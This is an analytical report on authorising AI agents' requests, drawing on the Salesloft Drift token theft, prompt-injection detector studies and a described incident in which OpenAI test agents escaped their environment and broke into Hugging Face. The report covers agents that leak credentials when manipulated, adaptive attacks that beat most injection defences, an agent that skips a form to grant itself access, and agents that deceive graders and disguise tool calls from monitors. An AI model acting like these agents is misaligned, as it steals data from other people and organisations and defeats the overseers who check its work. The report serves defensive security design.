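The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's threat team knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Later accounts, including Kolhe's, describe all 700 as exposed. The number that lost data is less clear, since some were certainly targeted without becoming victims. When CyberScoop reported on the breach in September, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that they were affected.

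The credential looked right in every request, but other details were suspicious. Clari/Salesloft told partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of network addresses, and the thief used others. One of the programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", an unlikely name for a website's chat agent. A chat agent also has no obvious reason to count a company's accounts or export every support case. Cloudflare found all this in its logs afterwards. It also searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced the tokens and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

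CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares two security companies that the thief targeted. Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's IP addresses, so the thief's attempts failed. Zscaler had no such rule and lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the theft had ended. Zscaler then revoked the token, though its security chief, Sam Curry, said that "it didn't really matter by that point".

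Salesloft, which owns Drift, was also a poor source of warning. The intruder had been active for about five months before Salesloft revoked anything. In its first notice, Salesloft mentioned only "a security issue", asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, and told those without a Salesforce connection that they were unaffected. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft had also passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and, Curry supposes, hundreds or thousands of others.

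### What better tokens and faster warnings would have changed

NIST and CISA published their final guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September 2026. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidelines limit a token's life to one hour and require it to name the service it is for. They cover tokens that AI agents use but leave out the wider risks of giving agents access. They are for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and are voluntary unless a policy or contract requires them.

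A one-hour limit on access tokens would have done less against this thief than it seems, because the thief also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get a new access token every hour. The export from Cloudflare also took less than four minutes. Zscaler is the clearest example of a customer that expiry could have saved. If unused connections had lapsed after two weeks, its connection might have been dead before the thief tried it. The earlier draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), allowed some flexibility on lifetimes where a system can revoke tokens or detect a compromise. That is reasonable only if detection is fast, and in this case nobody revoked the tokens until the theft was over.

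Naming the intended service wouldn't have helped here either, because the thief used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. That rule only stops a thief from using a token at a different service.

Sender-bound tokens address the theft more directly. Flanagan, in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, lists them among the most secure practices, together with revoking tokens as soon as the risk changes. One version is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP. If Drift and Salesforce had used it, each connection would have worked like this:

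1. Drift creates a pair of keys and uses the private one to sign its request for a token.
2. Salesforce issues a token that contains a hash of the public key.
3. With every later request, Drift sends the token and a new signed statement of the address it is contacting, the time and a hash of the token.
4. Salesforce checks that the key behind the signature is the one in the token.

Someone who has only the token fails at step 4. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says this protection would have prevented the replay of stolen tokens, which it calls the central issue in the attack. But the thief was inside Drift's cloud environment, and could have taken the private keys too if Drift had kept them in the same place as the tokens. The protection would have held if the keys had been in hardware that signs messages without releasing the key. The thief would then have had to stay inside Drift's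 systems to get each signature, and would have lost access as soon as Salesloft forced them out.

A rule on network addresses did work at Okta. It needed no new kind of token, and Drift had already published its addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that setting up such rules can take days or weeks of testing for each supplier, and Okta adds that many online services don't offer them. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a similar theft that began in late October, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, and used them to target its customers' Salesforce records. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says the same controls protected it.

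Shared signals would have changed less than their supporters claim. Kolhe cites the three days between the revocation on 20 August and the notice to Cloudflare on 23 August as evidence that revocation needs coordination. But the Salesforce tokens all gave access to one company's service, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them together. An instant signal on 20 August would still have reached Cloudflare three days after the theft ended on the 17th. Cloudflare could have replaced the 104 exposed tokens sooner, which was worth doing, but it couldn't have got its data back.

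A signal that reached every connected service at once would have helped more with Drift's other connections. Google revoked the tokens for Drift's email product separately, and customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final guidelines refer to current and emerging standards for revocation and for sharing signals.

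An early warning from another customer could have prevented more. The theft began on 8 August, and the thief didn't log in to Cloudflare's records until the 12th. If one of the first victims had reported it within those four days, Salesforce could have revoked the tokens in time. But Cloudflare and Zscaler learned of the theft from others after it was over, and Okta found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after the warnings. Salesforce was in the best position to notice, because it could see the same few addresses using Drift's tokens at one customer after another.

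These measures all target a thief who uses the agent's credential from somewhere else. Suppose instead that a visitor had used a website's chat window to instruct Drift's agent to export the support cases itself, and the agent had complied. The requests would have come from Drift's own addresses, with a token less than an hour old and a correct signature from Drift's key. Salesforce could have refused them only on the basis of their content.

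## Judging the requested action instead of the agent

Salesforce could have refused to export the support cases even without knowing whether anyone had manipulated Drift's agent. On the fifth view, Birch should judge every request this way, by whether someone with the right to authorise the action did so and how much harm the action could do.

Birch can judge the requested action from the request itself, which it holds at its own boundary until it decides. The evidence about the state of Alder's agent is all at Alder, and may be out of date a minute after Birch checks it. Ordinary software can compare the student number and the recipient with what the student approved, and an attacker can't change the result by rewording a planted instruction. The comparison works the same way whether the sender is a thief or an altered, manipulated or straying agent.

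If p is the chance that something is wrong with the agent, and H is the most harm it could do with its access, the expected harm is at most p × H. The other views try to estimate or reduce p, which depends partly on Alder's choice of model. Birch can't see that choice, but it sets H itself. If Birch has 20,000 students and lets the agent read one transcript instead of all of them, it cuts the number of transcripts at risk by a factor of 20,000, whatever p is.

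Many organisations want controls of this kind. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists respondents' most common requests to NIST, including a fixed layer that enforces policy, credentials with a limited scope, and least privilege for tools.

### The compiler and the billing file

The idea goes back to a story that the programmer Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers:

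1. Customers could use a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler would put debugging notes.
2. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory.
3. The same directory contained the customers' billing records.
4. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills.

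The compiler had Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the notes, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have included a capability for the notes with the request, but couldn't have included one for the billing file, because the customer never had one.

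If Birch lets Alder's agent read any transcript, the agent is in the same position as the compiler. The letter's author has no right to read any transcript, but can use the agent's right by planting a student number in the letter. If each student's own request instead gives the agent the right to read only that student's transcript, the letter's author can't get the agent to fetch another.

The remedy works less reliably for a language model than for a compiler. Hardy's compiler would have used the customer's capability only for the customer's notes, but a model that holds permissions for ten applicants might use any of them because a letter contained an instruction to do so. Alder should therefore give its agent permission for only one applicant at a time.

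Confused deputies are common among today's agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that during six months of attacks, the company's testers found several agents that held individual users' credentials but would respond to any authorised user of the internal network. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that every tool an agent reaches through MCP could create the same problem if the agent's credentials are too broad.

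### From a student through two agents to Birch

Delegation is the modern way to attach authority to a request. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed adding it to the login standards websites already use. In their design, one token identifies the person and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and specifies what the agent may do for the person and until when.

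Two existing extensions to OAuth provide much of what is needed to judge individual actions. Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify one action on one record. Traditional OAuth permissions are broad labels such as "read transcripts", and concern about them prompted this extension, according to NIST. Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step.

Suppose the student has a personal assistant, which is also an AI agent, and it passes the transcript job to Alder's records agent. Birch could handle the delegation like this:

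1. The assistant sends the student to Birch's login page. She signs in herself and approves two actions, confirming her enrolment and sending one transcript to Alder's admissions office. She also agrees that the assistant may pass the job to Alder's agent.
2. Birch's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, signs a token with these terms. The assistant passes the token to Alder's agent.
3. Alder's agent can't get the transcript with that token, because it names the assistant as the one acting. The agent presents it to Birch's authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a new token.
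4. The server checks that the first token is genuine and current, that the student agreed to this handover, and that the agent is asking for no more than she approved. It then issues a narrower token tied to the agent's own key.
5. Alder's agent sends the new token with a signed request. Birch's transcript service compares the two, sends the transcript and marks the token as used.

| Field | Token for the assistant | Token for Alder's agent | Birch's check on the final request |
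|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Student 4127 | Student 4127 | Is this the student whose transcript the agent wants? |
| Agent acting now | The assistant | Alder's records agent | Did this agent's key sign the request? |
| Earlier agent | None | The assistant | Recorded in the log |
| Actions | Confirm enrolment, send one transcript | Send one transcript | Is the agent asking for this and nothing else? |
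| Recipient | Alder's admissions office | Alder's admissions office | Is the transcript going there? |
| Expiry | Friday at 17:00 | Ten minutes after issue | Has the time run out? |
| Uses left | One | One | Has anyone used it already? |

The permissions can only shrink along the way. Writing ∩ for "what both sets have in common", the final request can do at most

(what the student may do) ∩ (what she delegated) ∩ (what Alder's agent may do).

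Vinay Thakker, technology chief of the company KloudStax, gives a similar rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent working for one person should have its own identity and also carry that person's, so the logs show both names. It should be able to do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do.

If Alder's agent follows an instruction in the letter to fetch student 5210's transcript, its request fails at the first row of the table. A request from a thief who has copied the token but not the agent's key fails at the second row.

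However, Token Exchange doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so Birch has to program its server to enforce that. The standard also requires the receiving service to base its decision on the current agent and treat earlier agents as information only. If Birch wants to refuse requests that began with a particular assistant, its authorisation server has to do so in step 4.

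The service at the end of a chain of agents often can't see the limits the person set, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, published by the access-control company Permit.io. NIST mentions a proposal called Transaction Tokens that would carry those limits along the whole chain.

The example also avoids a difficulty, because the student has an account at Birch and Birch issues both tokens. If Alder issued them, Birch would again have to rely on Alder. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) proposes that agents carry signed credentials that any receiving system can check and that trace their authority back to a legally responsible person or organisation. SpruceID sells this technology, but it also suggested that NIST build a demonstration comparing it with OAuth, which would be useful whichever did better.

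### Purchase mandates

Payments need a more exact kind of delegation, because a shop has to know what the customer agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. If the student is present while her shopping agent buys a textbook, the purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent puts the book in a cart, and the shop signs the contents and the price.
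2. The student's own device shows her the cart. She signs it with a key that the agent can't use, which creates a cart mandate.
3. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part, and whether she was present.

If a hidden instruction in a review gets the agent to order three copies, the student sees three copies in the cart before she signs. If the agent changes the order afterwards, her signature no longer matches it. The shop doesn't need to know whether anyone manipulated the agent.

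The protection is looser when she isn't there. In that case, she signs an intent mandate in advance that describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. Suppose her limit is $80, and one shop sells the book for $45 and another for $79. A planted instruction could send the agent to the more expensive shop, and the purchase would still satisfy the mandate.

### Rules that run outside the model

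A grant is useful only if something enforces it, and a language model is a poor choice for that job. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute recommend a policy engine, ordinary software that checks each tool call before it runs. The engine should refuse everything that no rule expressly permits, which they call the most critical pattern for securing agents. Birch's rule for transcripts could be:

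> The system should permit the request only if the student and the recipient match the token, the agent's key signed the request, and the token is current and unused.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also want the software to limit each database search to records the user is allowed to see. Other records then never enter the model's input, so no one can get the model to reveal them.

Fixed rules also restrain an agent that nobody has attacked. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an AI office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. If the permission system lets that agent request access but never grant it, the attempt fails whatever the agent's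 reasons.

The enforcing software can itself become a confused deputy. Thakker recommends a proxy, a program that attaches the credential to each call so that the agent never holds it. But a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will also attach them to a manipulated agent's requests, so it needs its own limits on which agent may contact which destination.

### NIST's design tenets

NIST's February 2026 concept paper left much of this open. In it, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it is deployed, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and what could limit the damage after an injection has worked.

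The responses helped to shape ten principles, which NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets together require that:

- each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
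- its access is minimal, temporary and revocable;
- people become involved when the stakes rise;
- what the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try;
- a tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

Separating permission from decision is the closest of these to the fifth view. A model decides what to try based on everything in its input, including the poisoned letter. If it also decided what it was allowed to do, one planted instruction could change both decisions. When separate software sets the limits, the letter can influence only what the agent attempts.

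NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation, and deterministic access decisions. Birch needs all four to protect its transcripts. Without delegation, Birch can't tell which student approved the request. If the delegation covers every transcript, the letter can still name another student. If the agent can edit the policy, an attacker can manipulate it into widening that policy. If a model makes the final decision, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the model approves it.

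NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The project plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. Until those exist, the tenets are a design goal, with no test results showing how well a complete system resists attack.

### Agents that gave away their credentials

If Birch assumes that any agent may be manipulated, it should also assume that an agent may reveal the secrets it holds. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested this for Okta by running several models in OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and chat apps.

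In the most striking test, an agent had to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It entered all its stored credentials in the email address field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, though nobody had asked it to reveal them. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to run without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about the models most companies use.

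In one test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker through Telegram. The computer's owner had earlier chosen "always allow" for some of the stored passwords.

The other test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account:

1. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve a login token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and displayed the token in a window on the owner's computer.
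2. The attacker reset the agent, which then had no memory of displaying the token.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent took one, with the token visible, and posted it in the chat.

In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token for a Gmail account, then immediately warned that the user should revoke it. Some agents refused, and those built on Claude often recognised suspicious requests, especially after repeated attempts.

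Kirk and Daly report single demonstrations and no success rates, so the tests show that agents can disclose secrets but not how often they do. Okta also sells products for controlling agents' access. Still, its main recommendation doesn't depend on the rate, because an agent can't disclose a secret it never had. A proxy or a chip that signs requests without releasing the key lets the agent work without holding the secret.

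The Telegram test also shows a limit of delegation. The attacker used the owner's account, so any delegation approved through that chat would have looked genuine. Similarly, someone who takes over the student's login at Birch can approve a transfer of her transcript, and every field in the table will match. Judging the action instead of the agent therefore shifts part of the problem to checking that the person authorising the action is really the account's owner.

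### Harm within the permissions

A manipulated agent can also do harm within its permissions. Thakker concedes that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

Suppose Birch lets students send transcripts to any email address, since employers and landlords ask for them too. The student tells her assistant to send one to "the admissions office at Alder". A web page the assistant reads gives a false address for that office. The assistant requests the right transcript, with the student's permission, and Birch sends it to a stranger. Birch has followed its rules, because the permission covered any recipient.

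Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent may need to read transcripts and email referees, but with both permissions it can email a transcript to a referee. Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM* reports that an analysis commissioned by the login company Ping Identity identifies such combinations as a new class of risk. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders all at once. Alder could divide the work so that the agent that reads letters can't send email.

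Narrower permissions answer part of the objection. If the permission names Alder's admissions office, and Birch looks up the address in a directory of universities, the false address has no effect. Birch could also deliver the transcript straight to Alder's admissions database, so that the records agent never receives a copy it could leak. That works if the agent only has to complete the file, but not if it has to read the grades.

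A narrower grant could have limited the Drift breach. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, argues that Drift's tokens gave access to more than any single workflow required. A token that could only add new sales contacts could not have been used to export Cloudflare's support cases. Kovalsky reports that in guidance from May 2026, US agencies and their allies told organisations to find out exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access.

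But someone has to know what the agent will need before it starts. That is easy if it needs only one transcript, but hard for a job such as "sort out my transfer", which might involve a housing office, a lender and a former employer. SpruceID acknowledges that least privilege is difficult to establish because agents are unpredictable. It suggests that an agent should ask for more access when it needs it, and that the approver should be able to understand each request without knowing the rest of the job. Narrow grants can also add up. If Alder's agent leaks one transcript from each of 40 properly authorised requests a day, it leaks 40 transcripts a day despite the limit on each request.

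Asking a person to confirm the exact details of a request covers some cases that no one could specify in advance. In the design that Biometric Update describes, an employee who wants to view a dashboard sees exactly what the agent will submit. Her confirmation covers one agent, one account, one dashboard and one action, and it expires if unused. For riskier requests, she has to supply something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key kept on her own device). Otherwise a manipulated agent could click "approve" itself.

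For a transcript, software that the agent doesn't control should draw a confirmation screen showing the student's name, the document and the recipient's full address. The student may still approve a false address if it looks plausible and she doesn't know the right one. She is also less likely to read the screen carefully if Birch asks her to confirm every small step. NIST adds that an agent's ability to ask its user for information could be used to request a password, so people shouldn't get used to typing secrets into such requests.

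Exact confirmation also can't help when the harm is in the agent's judgement, as with the CV whose hidden text raises the candidate's score. The recruiter couldn't have specified the correct score in a grant, because they were relying on the agent to work it out.

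## Whether manipulation shows before access is granted

If manipulation leaves no trace that Birch can see before it answers, Birch gains nothing by examining Alder's agent and may as well judge the requested action alone. Most supporters of the other views think manipulation usually leaves a trace. Even if they are right, the trace might not help Birch, because it might be visible only to Alder or appear only after the transcript has been sent.

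### Three places to look

The planted instruction starts as text in the recommendation letter. A program called an injection detector can scan the letter and flag anything that looks like an order to the agent.

Once the model reads the letter, the instruction affects the numbers the model computes to produce each word. MindGuard looks for traces of the instruction in some of these numbers, the attention weights. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it.

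Finally, the instruction may change the request.

| Where the trace could be | Who can normally see it | When it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | Alder, and whoever runs its model | Before the agent acts |
| The model's activity and written reasoning | Whoever runs the model, often a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic | While the agent is deciding what to do |
| The request | Birch | On arrival, before the transcript leaves |

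Birch can normally see only the request. If the agent attaches a covering note, Birch can scan that too, but the attacker doesn't need to put anything suspicious in it.

There is a limit to what any detector can learn from the request. Whatever rule Birch uses, it amounts to a set R of requests that Birch refuses. Write S(R) for the share of sound agents' requests that fall in R, and M(R) for the share of manipulated agents' requests that do. Then

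M(R) − S(R) ≤ D,

where D is the largest gap that any choice of R could produce. Statisticians call D the total variation distance between the two kinds of request. If manipulated agents send exactly the requests that sound agents send, D is zero, and Birch refuses the same share of both.

Suppose 90% of manipulated requests follow the same pattern as sound ones, and the other 10% are obviously wrong. If Birch is willing to refuse 1% of sound requests, it can catch at most 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9% of the manipulated ones. A better detector can't raise that figure without more information.

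### How well detectors find planted text

Alder has more information because it has the letter. Developers usually test an injection detector on a fixed collection of harmless texts and texts containing known attacks. They count how many attacks the detector misses and how many harmless texts it flags.

The attacks in the collection worked on some earlier model, and the detector's developers may well have trained it on similar ones. A real attacker can find out what the defence is and then write a new text. Even if a detector misses only 1% of attacks, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts.

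In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The automated attacks proposed a text, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to write the next one. The researchers also ran an online competition in which over 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

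Two of the 12 defences dealt only with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. The attacks beat these two defences 98% and 100% of the time. The table shows the other ten, which dealt with prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model classifies the text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% against each |
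| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a simple test task | Bypassed in every case |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Give the user's instructions more emphasis | Over 95% against each |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
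| StruQ | The same | Succeeded in every case |

Some of these defenses had looked excellent against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

The classifiers failed largely because many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office instructions. Nasr and colleagues say a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging far more harmless text. Alder would have the same problem. A sentence in a reference asking the reader to check something with the registrar could be an honest suggestion or an attack, and a detector given only that sentence can't distinguish the two.

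These are worst-case figures. Against the classifiers, the automated attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the attackers had plenty of computing power. Whoever wrote the student's letter gets no score back from Alder, although they could practise on a public detector. The human attackers had less feedback but still produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers in the strictest setting. On a selected set of cases, at least one of the hundreds of human attackers succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

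Planted instructions work less often on the newest models. The lowest success rate in the July 2026 benchmark was 2.0%, for Claude Opus 5. But the benchmark allowed only fifteen tries, a much easier test than a search that continues until something works, so the gap between 2.0% and 96% doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone away. The benchmark also measured whether the model obeyed, not whether anybody noticed. With a more resistant model, fewer manipulated requests reach Birch, but those that do are no easier to recognise.

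They may even be harder to recognise, because every manipulated request that reaches Birch comes from a text that has already got past Alder's model and any detector Alder runs. If Alder sent Birch the letter and Birch ran the same detector on it, the letter would pass again. So a detector that catches 90% of all attacks could catch almost none of those that reach Birch.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

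In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents got out of their test environment by exploiting flaws in a service inside it. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The company concluded that they did it to steal the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

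These agents strayed without an attacker planting anything, but Hugging Face still faced credential theft because they were using other people's credentials. The case is therefore a good test of whether a receiving system notices a misused credential, but only an indirect test of whether it would notice planted instructions.

The table combines information from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the report Hugging Face issued on 27 July.

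| Credential | How the agents got it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' access tokens | Found in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site | The right to publish on the site as those users |
| Secrets of a data-processing machine | The machine disclosed them while processing a malicious dataset | Access to protected data |
| The secret of a shared connector | Read with a compromised machine's own token | Administrator rights on several groups of machines, because of an old set-up error |
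| A key for signing identity tokens | Found among stored secrets | The ability to make new tokens that passed as genuine |
| A key to the private network | Found on compromised systems | A connection to a network of 181 devices |

The first row is closest to Birch's position. Those tokens were real, and Hugging Face's users publish datasets every day, so a check on identity and permissions would have given no reason to refuse access. The signing key is more worrying still because it let the agents make their own tokens, which would have passed even a perfect signature check.

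OpenAI dates the first command an agent ran on one of Hugging Face's machines to Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. According to noze, the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection probably took about two days. The company says it has since made sure that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

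### What the logs showed

noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or treated them as urgent enough. A system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts finally exposed the intrusion by connecting signals that had looked minor separately.

The much fuller picture that came later depended partly on luck. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base, then matched these with its own records. It obtained the outside logs only while fighting off the attack. The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets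 that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encryption. Birch would have had only its own records, some of them unreadable.

Failed actions were another possible clue. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. An agent with a narrow, familiar job shouldn't fail thousands of times, so suspending any account after a run of refusals might have slowed the attack. This would have worked less well against agents that spread their attempts over many accounts and machines. Forlini also reports that every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was a trial run, which simulates the effect without causing it, so an alarm triggered by actual deletions would not have gone off.

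Hugging Face concluded that the intruder was an AI system from the number of small actions it took across many short-lived environments. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was used, whose it was, or how many agents took part. Its first account left open whether someone had tricked a commercial model into helping or was running an open one without restrictions. Its later timeline refers to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents at about 700.

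Machine speed is of limited use as a warning sign here. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave like a very fast and tireless person. That makes sense where a credential normally belongs to a person or a simple program, but Birch already knows that Alder's requests come from an agent, and an uncompromised agent is fast and tireless too.

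Matching credentials linked the attack to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack, and had also seen the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison's (2026) favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker through a routine request to cancel credentials. By then, the attack had been over for a week.

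### What OpenAI could have seen

OpenAI had far better evidence than Hugging Face, and had it earlier. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI adds that the models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the test's automated graders. On 10 July, the day before the break-in, one agent posted the 14 users' tokens on a message board the agents had improvised. Someone reading this material as it was written could have stopped the agents before Hugging Face received the first malicious dataset.

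The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that an agent's condition can show before it gets access, but the signs didn't lead to a timely warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs in the preceding weeks. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

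OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have done better. One of them, auto-review, has a second model check risky tool calls before they run. When OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That is encouraging, but OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate. The recorded agents also weren't trying to get past auto-review, so the test has the same weakness as a fixed set of injections.

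Birch is also unlikely to see another company's reasoning logs. Even the independent investigators could publish only thirty verbatim excerpts, because OpenAI regarded the rest as intellectual property. An agent fooled by a letter might also reveal less than these agents did. Many of the texts that beat the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. A model that accepts this may sincerely describe the harmful request as part of its job.

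The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their tool calls as other calls, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

### What follows for the five views

Checking the agents' software would have done little about their motives, because they were running models that OpenAI had chosen to run. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attestation likewise did not change how well agents resisted planted instructions. But attestation could have helped against the stolen tokens. If each token had worked only with a key locked inside the user's own hardware, the agents could not have used the 14 they found in a public dataset.

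Hugging Face found the intruders through their behaviour, without knowing what they were, which supports watching behaviour. But it found them after they had taken credentials and private data, and AEGIS also reports its test attacks only after the first harmful step. Watching behaviour at the boundary therefore seems better at stopping later requests than the first, and an attacker may need only one request from Birch.

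Nasr and colleagues' results make provenance labels look better by comparison, since labels don't depend on recognising an attack. But none of the 12 defences they tested was a labelling system, so the results don't show that labels would withstand the same attacks. Labels might also have helped inside OpenAI, whose report lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident. A system that marked those messages as untrusted could have blocked the consequential actions that followed. Hugging Face received no labels, so it would have benefited only if OpenAI had enforced them.

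The dates weaken the case for relying on a voucher. The victim announced the attack on 16 July, and the operator, OpenAI, worked out its own part in it on the 20th. OpenAI has more expertise and better monitoring than almost any university, so Birch shouldn't assume that Alder would have noticed sooner. The 14 users whose tokens were in a public dataset evidently hadn't cancelled them either.

Judging the requested action needed the least information. Hugging Face checked where a dataset could load data from, but noze reports that the check covered outside addresses and overlooked the machine's own files. A rule against reading those files would have blocked the malicious dataset no matter who sent it or why. Similarly, the connector had administrator rights it should never have had. But the missing rule is easy to name afterwards, and agents that can try thousands of things will find whichever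 rule somebody forgot. The forged tokens are a further problem for this view, because a receiver that checks whether the right person authorised an action gets the wrong result if the attacker can sign the authorisation.

### Testing receivers with matched requests

Birch most needs to know how often a receiver that sees only requests could pick out the manipulated agent in time, and neither the detector tests nor the Hugging Face case measures this. Nasr and colleagues used attackers who adapt, but the defences they tested ran alongside the model, where the planted text was visible. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on records of what agents did, but most of the attacks did not adapt, and the detectors had much more information than a request contains.

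An experiment could combine the two approaches:

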